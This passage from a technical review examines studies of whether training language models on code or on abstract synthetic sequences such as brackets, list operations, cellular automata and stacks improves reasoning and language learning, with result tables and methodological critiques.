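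Finally, the team tested code in the last stage of training, when developers often switch to a smaller set of high-quality data. With 20% code in that set, reasoning improved by 3.6% and world knowledge by 10.1% compared with the model before this stage. Without code, reasoning did not improve and world knowledge rose by 3.1%. It is unclear why code would help a model answer trivia questions. The facts must have come from the text, so code may have made it easier for the model to retrieve or express facts it had already learned. Ruling out chance would require repeating the experiment with several seeds.

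### Code before mathematics

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran a narrower test in 2024. It further trained one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens of code, and another on 400 billion tokens of general data. Both copies then trained on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Two more copies skipped the first stage. One trained only on the mathematics, and the other on the mathematics and code mixed together. The table shows the percentage of problems each copy solved by writing out the steps in words.

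| Training | School word problems in English | Competition problems | School problems in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 37.2 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 37.6 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 36.3 |

Training on code first gave the best result on all three tests. Code beat general data by 0.9 to 2.8 points, and this is the right comparison because both take the same amount of training. The test of English word problems has about 1,300 problems, so the 2.8-point lead is less than twice its standard error. The consistent result across the three tests makes a real but small effect more likely.

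The order mattered here as well, since mixing the same code with the mathematics gave worse results than leaving the code out. DeepSeek suggested that a model this small could not learn from both at once. When the models could write Python programs to solve the problems, the mixed version did best, as one would expect of a model trained on code until the end.

Starting with code also helped a little outside mathematics. The model that had started with code scored 35.3% on a difficult selection of BigBench tasks, compared with 32.7% for the model that had started with general data. On an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, they scored 36.2% and 33.1%, respectively.

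### Leaving out one source at a time

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, approached the question from the other side. They were choosing data for Meta's small reasoning models, which have fewer than a billion parameters. They trained one model on a full set of sources and others on the same set with one source missing, and then measured the loss on three selections of text representing code, mathematics and general knowledge. The value of a source is

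value = loss without the source − loss with it

For example, if the loss on mathematics were 2.1 without StarCoder, a large collection of source code, and 2.0 with it, StarCoder's contribution would be 0.1. A negative contribution would mean that the source raises the loss. Training sampled tokens from every source with equal probability, so a source did not look valuable just because it was large.

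Leaving out StarCoder made the models worse at code and mathematics but made little difference to general knowledge. StarCoder helped with mathematics more than a collection of mathematical web pages helped with code, the reverse of what many researchers had assumed. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, was the most valuable source for code, mathematics and general knowledge.

Wikipedia contributed little to mathematics or code, but it was necessary for learning facts. At least for these subjects, training on Wikipedia seems to teach models mostly what it contains, and little that helps with other kinds of sequence.

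The measure has a weakness, because Zhao and colleagues took the three selections from the same kinds of sources that they used for training. The general-knowledge selection includes text from Wikipedia, so leaving Wikipedia out of training would raise the loss there even if the model had only become less used to its style. The mathematics selection includes Algebraic Stack, which consists of mathematical programs, so some of StarCoder's apparent benefit for mathematics may be a benefit for code. A lower loss also does not guarantee more correct answers, though the DeepSeek test, which counted correct answers, points the same way.

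### Common sense at two model sizes

Most of these studies average commonsense scores with scores on other kinds of reasoning, but Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) report them separately in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and selected sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, and calculated the correlation between the share of code and the score on each test. A correlation of 1 means that the score rises in a straight line as the share of code rises, −1 means that it falls in a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

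| Test | What it asks | Correlation with code, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | What happens next in an everyday scene | −0.94 |
| PIQA | Which way of doing a practical task would work | −0.77 |
| SIQA | How people feel or react in a social situation | 0.51 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.35 |
| CommonsenseQA | General everyday knowledge | 0.24 |

Models trained on mixtures with more code tended to do worse on physical common sense and apparently better on social common sense. With nine mixtures, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. The losses on HellaSwag and PIQA pass that threshold, but none of the gains does.

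The losses may be due to the reduction in web text rather than to code itself. In these mixtures, more code meant less web text, as in the competitive setting of Petty and colleagues. Web pages describe everyday scenes and practical tasks, which programs rarely do. The selected sources also included some code from GitHub, which makes the comparison less clear. An additive experiment with the same tests would show whether code does harm when the amount of web text stays the same.

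The effects also changed with model size. In the 240-million-parameter models, the average commonsense score fell as code increased, with a correlation of −0.86. Scores on several individual tests moved in opposite directions at the two sizes. Fan and colleagues found a similar reversal when they changed the source of the web text. Educational pages raised scores on tests of logical inference between sentences by 5.0 points in the small models and lowered them by 4.4 in the larger ones.

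They also found that a mixture which improved scores on one commonsense test often lowered scores on others. The average over such tests can therefore stay the same while individual scores change considerably. This may be why Aryabumi and colleagues reported a modest overall gain in reasoning while Fan and colleagues found clear losses on two tests.

All of these models are small by current standards, and the largest one pre-trained with code has 2.8 billion parameters. Some results reversed between 240 million and 1 billion parameters, so it is risky to extend the findings in the table below to larger models.

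| Kind of task | Effect of adding code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turning sentences into formal expressions | Helps with new sentence structures | About 10 points better than the same amount of extra text (Petty and colleagues) |
| Mathematics | Helps, up to a point | Arithmetic peaked at 40–50% code (Petty and colleagues); code before mathematics added 0.9 to 2.8 points (DeepSeek) |
| Reading and inference, averaged over many tests | Helps modestly | 3.4% better at 25% code, and over 8% when most of the code came early (Aryabumi and colleagues) |
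| Common sense | Mixed: physical worse, social uncertain | Losses on two tests, possibly from having less web text; effects vary with model size (Fan and colleagues) |
| Recall of facts | Usually harms | 3.4% worse at 25% code and 31% worse at 75% (Aryabumi and colleagues) |
| Rewriting English sentences in the passive | Harms | Large losses of uncertain size (Petty and colleagues) |
| Understanding indirect replies | No clear effect | Slopes close to zero and scores close to guessing (Petty and colleagues) |
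| Average over BigBench | No clear effect | Wider spread and a better upper quartile, but no significant change in the average (Petty and colleagues) |

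## Which features of code matter

The mixture experiments varied how much code a model trained on, but not what the code contained. Petty and colleagues point to several features of code that might help with other tasks. Programs follow a strict syntax, have a definite meaning, and use the same variables and functions repeatedly. They also set out procedures step by step, and many include comments in plain language.

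If one of these features explains the gains, removing it should reduce them:

| Feature | How it might help | What to expect if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict syntax | Practice with nested, well-formed structures | Breaking the syntax lowers scores, even if names and comments survive |
| Variables | Practice in following a value as it changes | Mixing up the names lowers scores, but renaming them consistently does not |
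| Step-by-step procedure | Practice in dividing a problem into ordered steps | Rewriting a program as numbered steps in English does no harm |
| Comments | Plain-language descriptions next to procedures | Deleting or shuffling the comments lowers scores |

### Training on one language at a time

Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical…*, tested some of these predictions by training small GPT-2 models from random weights, each on about 200 million tokens from a single source. The sources were ten computer languages and three collections of ordinary text. They then gave each model three solved logic problems and had it classify the hypothesis in a new one as proved, disproved or unknown.

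The model trained on Python got 34% right, the one trained on Wikipedia got 14%, and the two trained on web pages got 0%. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. The web-page models scored zero because they repeated phrases from the prompt or invented answers outside the three options, so the test mostly measured whether a model could copy the format of the examples. The model trained on HTML, which mainly describes the layout of web pages and has no variables of its own, got 33%.

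Uchiyama and colleagues then altered the Python. Without comments, accuracy fell to 23%. When they also either replaced each name with a random string or mixed up the names within each program, it fell to zero. They concluded that models learn from the dependencies in code, meaning one line's references to variables set in another. But the random strings were consistent, so every dependency remained, and accuracy was still zero. A simpler explanation is that comments and names contain most of the English in a program, and the test questions were in English.

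Code's advantage also reversed with further training. After the researchers fine-tuned larger versions of the models on 10,000 logic problems, the model pre-trained on web pages scored 50% and the Python model 34%. They trained each model with only one seed.

### Thirteen ways to alter a program

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered code in many more ways, but for fine-tuning rather than pre-training. They collected programming requests that did not depend on a particular language and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the answers, producing 120,000 examples spread evenly over ten languages, including Python, Java, C and Rust. A second set contained 120,000 ordinary requests and answers with no programming. The two sets are the same size but contain different questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of code.

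One study fine-tuned 14 models from five families (Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2), in eight sizes up to 8 billion parameters. It compared each original model with versions fine-tuned on code, on ordinary language, and on an equal mixture of the two. Either the code version or the mixture performed best on 64% of language tasks, 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks, and every code-writing task.

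The 64% is weak evidence because two of the four options included code, so one of them would come first half the time by chance. If any kind of fine-tuning always beat no fine-tuning, that chance would rise to two-thirds. The 86% for mathematics and code understanding is well above both chance rates.

In the main experiment, Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered versions of the same answers. One of the original programs removes the vowels from a word and puts a dot before each remaining letter. The table shows how each alteration changes this program, and whether they classed it as a change to structure or meaning.

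| Alteration | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all spaces and line breaks | `'.' + char.lower()` becomes `'.'+char.lower()` | Structure |
| Pseudocode | `IF not vowel THEN` | Structure |
| Flowchart | A box "Read char" leads to a decision "Vowel?" | Structure |
| Numbered steps in English | "Append '.' before consonants" | Structure |
| Imaginary language | `result.append` becomes `glorf add` | Structure |
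| Rename variables | `char` becomes `var_4` | Meaning |
| Replace keywords with nonsense | `if` becomes `garply` | Meaning |
| Replace keywords with foreign words | `for` becomes `para` | Meaning |
| Delete comments | "Read input" disappears | Meaning |
| Shuffle comments within a program | "Read input" moves to the wrong line | Meaning |
| Swap comments between programs | A comment about a queue replaces "Process and print the result" | Meaning |
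| Improve comments | "Removes vowels and prefixes consonants with '.'" | Meaning |
| Add absurd comments | "Code may summon aliens" | Meaning |

Most alterations lowered scores. Changes to structure lowered them more than changes to meaning, especially in mathematics and code, and the difference was clearer in larger models. The paper shows these effects in bar charts but does not give their size in points.

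Several changes to the code did little or no harm. On tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat the original programs despite using far fewer tokens. Programs with nonsense keywords or misleading comments often did as well as programs with milder changes. Numbered steps in English generally did worst.

These results count against two of the proposed explanations. The step-by-step procedure alone does not seem to be enough, since numbered steps containing the same procedure worked less well than code. Comments do not seem essential either, since replacing them with nonsense did no serious damage. The success of pseudocode and flowcharts suggests that models benefit from a compact layout of loops and decisions, even if it doesn't follow the syntax of a real programming language.

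The broader claim that structure matters more than meaning is less certain, because the two categories overlap. Nonsense keywords break a program's syntax, but they count as a change of meaning. Pseudocode and flowcharts count as damage to structure, although they were often harmless. Some of the harm may also come from models copying badly formatted training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on answers without spaces may leave spaces out of its own answers, which could lower its score even when its reasoning is sound.

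The programming language made only a small difference. Python tended to help most with language tasks, while Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics. Each single-language set had only about 12,000 examples, so these results are not directly comparable with those for the full set.

All of these models had already seen code in pre-training. A model that knows Python can probably work out that "garply" stands for "if", but a model learning from scratch has no such knowledge to draw on. This may be why renaming variables had so little effect here, when random names had reduced accuracy to zero in the experiment by Uchiyama and colleagues. The study shows which kinds of code are useful to a model that can already program, but it is much weaker evidence about which features matter in pre-training.

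### Objects moved between boxes

Following a variable through a program resembles keeping track of objects in a story. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested whether training on code improves this ability. A short version of their task looks like this:

- **Start:** Box 0 contains the car, and Box 1 contains the map.
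- **Changes:** Move the map from Box 1 to Box 0. Remove the car from Box 0.
- **Answer:** Box 0 contains the map, and Box 1 contains nothing.

The real problems had seven boxes and up to 12 changes. Kim and colleagues compared five text models with versions that the models' developers had trained further on code. The table separates boxes whose contents never changed from boxes whose contents changed at least once. For unchanged boxes, the model only has to copy the starting description. The figures for changed boxes are weighted averages of the paper's detailed results.

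| Text model and code version | Unchanged boxes, text model | Unchanged boxes, code version | Changed boxes, text model | Changed boxes, code version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 7 billion | 65.5 | 90.9 | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 13 billion | 77.1 | 95.7 | 17.9 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 70 billion | 99.0 | 99.4 | 49.2 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion | 71.8 | 97.2 | 6.5 | 38.4 |
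| Gemma and CodeGemma, 8 billion | 95.8 | 91.3 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| Random guesses from the objects mentioned with each box | 41.1 | – | 14.1 | – |

All five code versions did better on changed boxes, but both models in the smallest Llama pair scored below random guessing. DeepSeek gained the most, at almost 32 points. DeepSeek-Coder had trained on 2 trillion additional tokens, four times as many as Code Llama.

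Some of these gains may have little to do with tracking. The DeepSeek text model failed to copy more than a quarter of the unchanged boxes, so it did poorly even when there was nothing to track. Chat training, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the smallest Llama 2 from 5.8 to 24.9 on changed boxes, more than code training did. Kim and colleagues forced every answer into the right format, but a model can still fail to infer the task from the examples.

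The 70-billion-parameter pair is better evidence, because both models copied unchanged boxes almost perfectly. The code version's lead grew from 4.7 points after one change to 10.5 after two, 16.1 after three and 19.1 after four. We would expect this growth if training on code had improved the model's ability to follow a changing state.

Like other comparisons of Llama 2 with Code Llama, this one doesn't control for Code Llama's extra training, which was 500 billion tokens. It also can't separate the effect of variables from the effects of code's other features. Experiments with a simulated stack separate them more directly.

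Additional training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. It raised the overall scores of three models that had already trained on code by only 1.9 to 2.7 points, and it lowered the overall score of the text model Mistral from 45.7 to 38.3. These results are only weak evidence that code has something that step-by-step mathematics lacks, because Mistral's mathematics data was tiny compared with the code data in the other experiment.

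### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked backwards from a model's answers to the documents that had shaped them. They used influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

influence of d = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

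Here ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on document d, and ∇f is the gradient of the log-probability of the answer. H describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million pre-training documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. One mathematical question was to find the slope of the line through (79, 47) and (80, 25), which is (25 − 47) / (80 − 79) = −22.

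The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. For these, the influential documents more often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. Documents that explained or computed a slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. Seven documents did this in code, including a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line.

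Code was more common among the influential documents than in the training data as a whole. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites covering topics that include programming and mathematics, appeared about ten times as often as expected. Other code appeared about twice as often as expected.

However, code was just as over-represented among the documents that made the correct answers less likely. It was also over-represented for control questions that required no reasoning, such as one that stated a slope and then asked for it. The ranking therefore shows that code affects how these models answer mathematical questions, but not that it improves their reasoning overall.

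The slope example also isn't distant transfer, because a program that computes (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) contains the method the question requires. The model can learn the method from it as it can from a textbook. If much of the benefit of code for mathematics comes from such programs, the calculations they contain matter more than syntax or variables.

The analysis covered only a small sample of the training data, and it left out the attention layers and all later fine-tuning. But in a separate check, removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, so the scores do contain some causal information.

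### Tests where code did not help

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven experiments from cognitive psychology. In one, the player inflates an imaginary balloon to earn money and loses everything if it pops. Another tests whether the player plans ahead from knowledge of where each choice leads or repeats choices that were rewarded. Larger models did better on average and planned more, but training on code had no substantial effect on either measure.

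This is weak evidence against a benefit from code. Only three of the study's 35 models counted as code-trained. All three were versions of Code Llama, and the study included the matching Llama 2 model for only two of them. The models listed as having no code training included text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had built from a Codex model, and Llama 2, whose training data was 4.5% code. The study therefore compared models trained on a lot of code with models trained on some, and it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

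*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers a more direct challenge. It compares models trained on a full set of data with models trained without its code or without its mathematics. Removing the code raised the average mathematics score at all four model sizes, by 0.9 to 2.1 points if each test counts equally. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, so this small average gain may not be reliable. Removing the mathematics lowered the average by 13 to 16 points. Code was clearly no substitute for mathematics, and models that already train on plenty of mathematics may have little to gain from the calculations in programs.

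## Abstract sequences that prepare a network for language

Source code contains calculations, English comments and meaningful names, any of which could help with a later task. A simple algorithm can produce sequences without these, such as matching brackets or sorted lists of arbitrary symbols. If training on such abstract data makes a network better at English, the gain cannot come from facts or vocabulary. Training on random sequences had already helped networks control simulated bodies, but it seems to make them worse at language.

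In the recent experiments, a network trains briefly on abstract data and is then pre-trained on text as usual. Most studies report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

### Music, Java and pairs of numbers

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) ran an early version of this experiment in *Learning Music Helps You Read*. They used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained each LSTM on one kind of data, froze it, and then trained new word vectors on Spanish.

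| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 513.7 |
| Random words, with the frequencies of Spanish | 493.2 |
| Piano music | 256.2 |
| Pairs of numbers, nested | 171.0 |
| Pairs of numbers, free to cross | 170.3 |
| Java code without comments | 139.1 |
| Japanese | 108.5 |
| English | 85.3 |
| Spanish | 52.3 |

In the paired data, every number appears twice. In one version, the pairs are nested and close in reverse order, as in 5 8 8 5. In the other, they may cross, as in 5 8 5 8. The LSTMs did equally well with both versions, so they seem to have benefited from matching numbers with their earlier occurrences rather than from nesting.

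Music's lead over random words may be partly due to the random words making networks worse. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, added a comparison with untrained networks that had random weights. Networks trained on independently drawn words did worse than the untrained ones, and LSTMs did especially badly, probably because earlier words in such data don't help predict later ones, so the networks don't learn to keep track of them.

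Ri and Tsuruoka, by contrast, found that nested pairs helped more than crossing ones when the two members of a pair were different symbols, like an opening and a closing bracket. Real languages still worked better than any artificial one. Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, found that artificial data helped more with English comprehension tasks when its tokens depended on each other over longer distances, though the networks also tended to learn misleading shortcuts.

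In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky later moved to a transformer the size of GPT-2 and tested it on English, Japanese and Basque. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) returns to music and attributes its benefit to parallels with language, such as notes forming phrases as words form clauses. The parallels are plausible, but music and language share so many patterns that the analogy doesn't show which ones help.

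### Brackets that cross

The two early experiments with frozen networks show which data prepares a network best, but not whether preparation works better than ordinary training. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights in both phases. They expected the best abstract data to have nested dependencies, as language does, and to follow rules that a transformer can learn well enough to apply to longer sequences.

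They trained a 160-million-parameter model first on one of several kinds of data, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. For each kind of data, the table gives the loss on new web text with the best first-phase length they tried.

| First phase | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.780 |
| Many kinds of bracket, free to cross | `([{])}` | 3.741 |
| Many kinds of bracket, nested | `([{}])` | 3.743 |
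| One kind of bracket | `((()))` | 3.760 |
| Copied sequences | `123123` | 3.792 |
| Random numbers | – | 3.798 |
| Random binary digits | – | 3.810 |
| Additional web text | – | 3.754 |

Crossing brackets gave the lowest loss and needed about 33 million tokens, half as many as nested brackets. Longer training on brackets eventually did harm. Training first on copying or random data was worse than having no first phase.

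The last row complicates this result, because a first phase of ordinary web text produced two-thirds of the improvement. By Hu and colleagues' measure, each update on this text saved 6.65 later updates on the same kind of text, almost as many as the 7.15 for crossing brackets. One update on web text cannot by itself be worth more than six others on the same kind of text, so much of the saving probably came from training in two phases, each with its own gradual increase in the learning rate. The brackets' lead over additional web text, 0.013, is smaller than the margin reported for either score.

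The saving persisted in a larger model with 1 billion parameters. With a first phase of about 30 million bracket tokens, it needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that ordinary training reached with 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the bracket rule itself mattered. They generated data with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples, but without requiring brackets to match. All three versions worked less well than data that followed the rule, and the version with the same triple frequencies came closest. The rule therefore contributed something beyond short-range statistics.

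The network also seems to have reused what it learned. The researchers identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets, and after training on English they disabled the other half. The network did better with the remaining heads than with the same number chosen at random.

### List operations and less text

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried a wider range of algorithms. Three worked best before large collections of text and code:

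- **Set:** remove repeated symbols, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2.
- **Sort:** put symbols in order, so that 3 1 2 becomes 1 2 3.
- **Union:** combine two lists without repeats, so that 1 2 and 2 3 become 1 2 3.

The smaller models were the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters. After training on 2.1 million tokens of list operations, a model needed 55% of the usual 655 million tokens of web text to reach the same loss. The list data was 0.3% the size of the full web text. For source code, the model needed 67% of the usual data. For mathematics problems, it needed 86%, after a longer first phase of 10.4 million tokens.

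In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, union data reduced perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. In another test at this size, a model trained on 82 million tokens of abstract data needed only 66% of the web text, or 75% of the code, to match ordinary training.

These savings may partly reflect a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues tuned the list lengths and the amount of abstract training, but took the settings for ordinary training from published recipes. In the smaller models, training on web text and code began at the full learning rate. Networks with random weights usually train better when the learning rate rises gradually, and a short phase of easy data may have had a similar effect. The models also saw only about five tokens of web text per parameter, a quarter of the amount researchers commonly use for efficient training, and pre-training tends to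 help most when data is scarce.

Improvements on other tests were small. Accuracy on easy science questions rose from 37.3% to 38.2%, and on HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes, from 27.6% to 28.3%.

### Grids that follow a hidden rule

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tuned their baselines more carefully and used larger models. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. The researchers generated training data from such grids as follows:

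1. Fill a grid of 12 by 12 cells with random digits from 0 to 9.
2. Give a tiny neural network random weights. It takes a cell and its eight neighbours and determines the cell's next digit.
3. Apply this network repeatedly to every cell, which produces a series of grids.
4. Cut each grid into blocks of 2 by 2 cells and treat each block as a token. This gives 36 tokens per grid and 10⁴ = 10,000 possible tokens.
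5. Discard any series that a standard compression program can shrink to half its size or less, because its patterns are too simple.

The language model then predicts the next token. Because each series follows its own randomly drawn rule, the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and cannot rely on memorized facts.

The main comparison used a 1.6-billion-parameter model, with 164 million tokens in each kind of first phase. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings for each method and averaged the results over four seeds. These are the perplexities after training on text, code or mathematics.

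| First phase | Web text | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 1.92 | 8.11 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 1.84 | 7.70 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 1.85 | 7.91 |
| General web text | 14.69 | 1.89 | 8.14 |
| Educational web pages | 14.66 | 1.89 | 8.16 |

Training first on cellular automata lowered perplexity on web text by 5.7%, nearly three times as much as training first on brackets. A first phase of text had almost no effect here, so training in two phases cannot explain the gain. Text was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers discarded its word vectors between phases. But the automata still gave a perplexity about 5% lower than a first phase of educational pages that was ten times as long and kept its word vectors.

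The benefit did not shrink in the largest model. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, had a perplexity 6% lower than with ordinary training, compared with 4% lower for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model's training used more than 30 tokens per parameter, so undertraining is less likely to explain the benefit than in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

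The least compressible grids helped most with web text, while simpler ones helped most with code. Code is more compressible than web text, so Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the abstract data to that of the target.

Gains on reasoning tests were less clear. On school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On selected BigBench tasks, the score for four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score for one attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. Repeated attempts help a model more when its answers vary more, so the higher four-attempt score does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

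| Study | First training data | Parameters | Size relative to the full text data | Gain on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Crossing brackets | 1 billion | 2% | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | 124 million | 0.3% | Same loss with 45% less text |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | 1.3 billion | 1.2% | Same loss with 34% less text |
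| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 1.6 billion | 1.8% | Perplexity 5.7% lower |
| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 3 billion | 0.2% | Perplexity 6% lower |

### A stack and a queue

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so it can hide a change in one ability. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change after training on a simulated stack.

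A stack is a memory in which the last item in is the first item out, like a pile of plates. "Push" adds an item and "pop" removes one. In a queue, by contrast, the first item in is the first out, as in a line at a shop. The same operations therefore leave different contents:

| Operation | Stack, top first | Queue, front first |
|---|---|---|
| Push A | A | A |
| Push B | B, A | A, B |
| Pop | A | B |
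| Push C | C, A | B, C |

The network receives only the operations, followed by a separator, and has to output the final contents. The correct output is C, A for the stack and B, C for the queue. (The appendix specifies this top-first order for the stack, although an example in the main text lists the contents in reverse.) The real sequences have 128 input tokens. The loss counts only the answer, because the operations are mostly arbitrary.

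The algorithm assigned the symbols without regard to meaning, but they came from the language model's own vocabulary, so the researchers could keep the whole network for the next phase, including its token vectors and output layer.

They trained two sizes of SmolLM, a small open model, on educational web pages. The 135-million-parameter model trained on 2.69 billion tokens and the 360-million-parameter model on 7.20 billion. The stack phase added about 1% to this training. To find good settings for ordinary training, they ran 16 full trials of the smaller model from random weights. They did not retune the text phase for the stack version, so the comparison favored the baseline.

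### Better at chains of facts

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 20,000 questions from one of three collections: MuSiQue, HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question requires several facts from the supplied passages. To answer a chain question, such as who is the mayor of the city where a certain writer was born, the model has to find the city before the mayor. For a comparison question, such as which of two films came out first, it can look up the two dates in either order.

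The researchers pre-trained three 135-million-parameter models for each condition and fine-tuned each one three times, which gave nine fine-tuned models per condition. The score is F1 over the words of the answer. In the last row, the stack phase came after the text.

| Order of training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Stack, then text | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
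| Text, then stack | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

Starting with stack training raised scores by 3.9 points on MuSiQue, 2.2 on HotpotQA and 0.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although the loss on ordinary text was about the same. At 360 million parameters, scores rose on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but hardly changed on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the loss on text was slightly worse. The results at this larger size could owe more to chance, because the researchers pre-trained only one model per condition and fine-tuned it three times.

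Scores rose for every type of chain question in all three collections, but they did not rise consistently for questions that compare or combine independent facts. A general improvement in reading would probably have helped with both kinds, so the model seems to have learned something more specific from the stack about following one step with another.

All of these models were fine-tuned on the same kind of question before the test. The results show that stack training helped them learn the task from examples, but they don't show that it would help a model without fine-tuning.

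A synthetic task gave a clearer result. The model is given the links of a closed loop of 10 symbols in random order, such as C→D, A→B and B→C, and has to name the symbol one to four steps from a given start. Three steps from A, for example, is D. Shinnick and colleagues trained a four-layer network on text, then fine-tuned it on the loops. With stack training before the text, the network became nearly perfect at every distance. Without it, the network had a lower loss on the text but still made errors on four-step questions at the end of fine-tuning.

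This finding is hard to reconcile with the large savings in text that Jiang and colleagues reported. Their smallest models were about the same size as the smaller SmolLM, but in the new study a first phase on abstract data did not improve loss. The stack may be worse for this purpose than the list operations. The new study also had a better-tuned baseline and four times as much text per parameter, and either could have removed an advantage that came from easier training. Lee and colleagues found an improvement under similar conditions, but with larger models and different abstract data.

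### Why the queue did not help

The queue-trained model did worse on the three sets of questions than a model that started from random weights, and it also did poorly on the loops. The stack and queue versions used the same input sequences and about the same amount of computation, and their losses on text were similar. Additional training alone therefore cannot explain the stack's benefit.

One possible reason, which Shinnick and colleagues did not test, is that a queue is easier than a stack to solve by a shortcut. Each pop in a queue removes the oldest symbol, so the final contents are always the most recently pushed symbols, and their number is pushes minus pops. After three pushes and one pop, the answer is the last two symbols pushed. A network can find this by counting and copying. In a stack, each pop removes the newest remaining symbol, so the network has to match pops with pushes,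 much as it would match brackets.

In a third version, the researchers kept the stack but listed its final contents in random order, so the network still had to work out which symbols remained. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a network trained this way did nearly as well as one trained on the ordinary stack. It did slightly worse on MuSiQue and learned the loops more slowly. Knowing which symbols remain seems to matter more than listing them in order.

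### Before, during or after

Stack training gave the largest average gain when it came before training on text. Shinnick and colleagues also tried moving it to a point 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the way through the text training. The three middle positions gave smaller gains, and stack training after all the text gave none. If the stack simply taught a useful skill, training on it last should also have helped.

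The learning rate matters when stack training comes last, because a high rate can overwrite what the network has learned. At the rate used when stack training came first, the MuSiQue score fell to 23.6. The researchers tried two lower rates, and the lowest gave the 37.9 in the table, about the same as text alone. They report no such search for the middle positions, which might do better with tuning. The paper describes the middle positions as mixing abstract data with language, but each was a separate block of stack training, so the experiment does not show what would happen if stack and text sequences alternated throughout.

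The loop results ruled out the simple explanation that the network benefits from whatever it practised most recently. Stack training directly before the loops helped when the network had not trained on text. But when the network had already trained on text, stack training before the loops reduced its four-step accuracy below that of text alone. Stack training seems to help only if the network has not yet trained on text.

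The advantage lasted. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model from several stages of its training on text, and the one that had started with the stack scored higher at every stage, even after billions of tokens. Repeating the stack phase three more times raised the average scores on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but lowered the score on MuSiQue.

### Shuffled weights and matched weights

Abstract training might help only by giving the weights a better overall size, which can make later training easier. To test this, Shinnick and colleagues applied two controls to a network that had just trained on the stack.

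The first resembled the matched random control from the frozen GPT-2 study. It drew new weights for each matrix from a normal distribution with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the trained ones:

w ~ N(μ, σ²)

However, a trained matrix may also contain a few unusually large weights, which a normal distribution would rarely produce.

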